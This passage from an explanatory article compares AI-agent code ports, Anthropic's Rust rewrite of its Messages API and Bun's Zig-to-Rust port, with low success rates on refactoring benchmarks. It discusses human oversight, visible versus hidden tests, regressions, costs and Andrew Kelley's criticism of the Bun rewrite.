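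Customers' software reaches Claude mainly through the Messages API. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that Claude wrote the first version of the core in about a week, but that checking it was harder than writing it. Users of a live system often depend on quirks that no test covers, so the engineers used the running Python API as the standard, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed differences between the two versions.

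TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that the code took months of testing and human review to get ready for customers. Anthropic reports that the new version uses about 70% less processor time per request, a large saving for a service whose traffic had grown roughly 1,800 times since early 2024. But that figure measures speed and doesn't show how closely the new version matches the old one.

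### Why ports succeed when benchmark runs fail

At least for the Messages API, newer models explain some of the difference between the results of these ports and those of SWE Refactor Bench, which accepted only 5.4% of its runs. The conditions were also very different.

In a benchmark run, nobody corrects the agent if it misunderstands the task or stops early. Li and colleagues, for example, allowed no human help. A developer who sees that an agent has translated 12 of 52 commands can tell it to continue. Developers can also choose the order of the work and make design decisions. In the Copilot port, they could catch a mistake in one pull request before later code depended on it.

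The production teams could also let their agents see and run the tests, so an agent could keep working until everything passed. Bun runs JavaScript, so tests written in JavaScript can run on both the Zig and the Rust version. RepoMod-Bench and SWE Refactor Bench hide their tests, which makes a pass harder to get and stronger as evidence. Bun's 19 regressions show that code can pass a large visible suite and still behave differently from the original.

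Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, has a sharper objection to relying on that suite. He asks why tests that supposedly guarantee the Rust version failed to catch the bugs in the Zig version, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026). In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Kelley also blames Bun's troubles on the quality of its code. He has a stake in the dispute, since Bun was a prominent user of his language, but his question is a good one. The Rust version is safer partly because the compiler now rules out many memory errors that the tests missed, except inside unsafe blocks, which still hold about 27,000 lines. The compiler also can't tell whether the new code does what the old code did, so the team still depends on tests for that.

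The Bun port cost more than a thousand times as much as an average SWE Refactor Bench task did with GPT-5.6 Sol at its best setting. Bun is only about 31 times as long as the average language task in that benchmark, so the port also cost much more per line.

A company can merge an imperfect port and repair it later. Under SWE Refactor Bench's all-or-nothing scoring, any one of Bun's 19 regressions could have reduced the score to zero. The benchmark's audit might also have flagged Rust that follows the old code too closely, although Bun began as a line-for-line port of part of a Go program.

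A benchmark could narrow this gap by measuring how much work it takes to finish a failed translation. AlphaTrans did this for four projects by recording how long developers took to repair them. A team deciding whether to start a port would learn more from repair times than from a score of zero.
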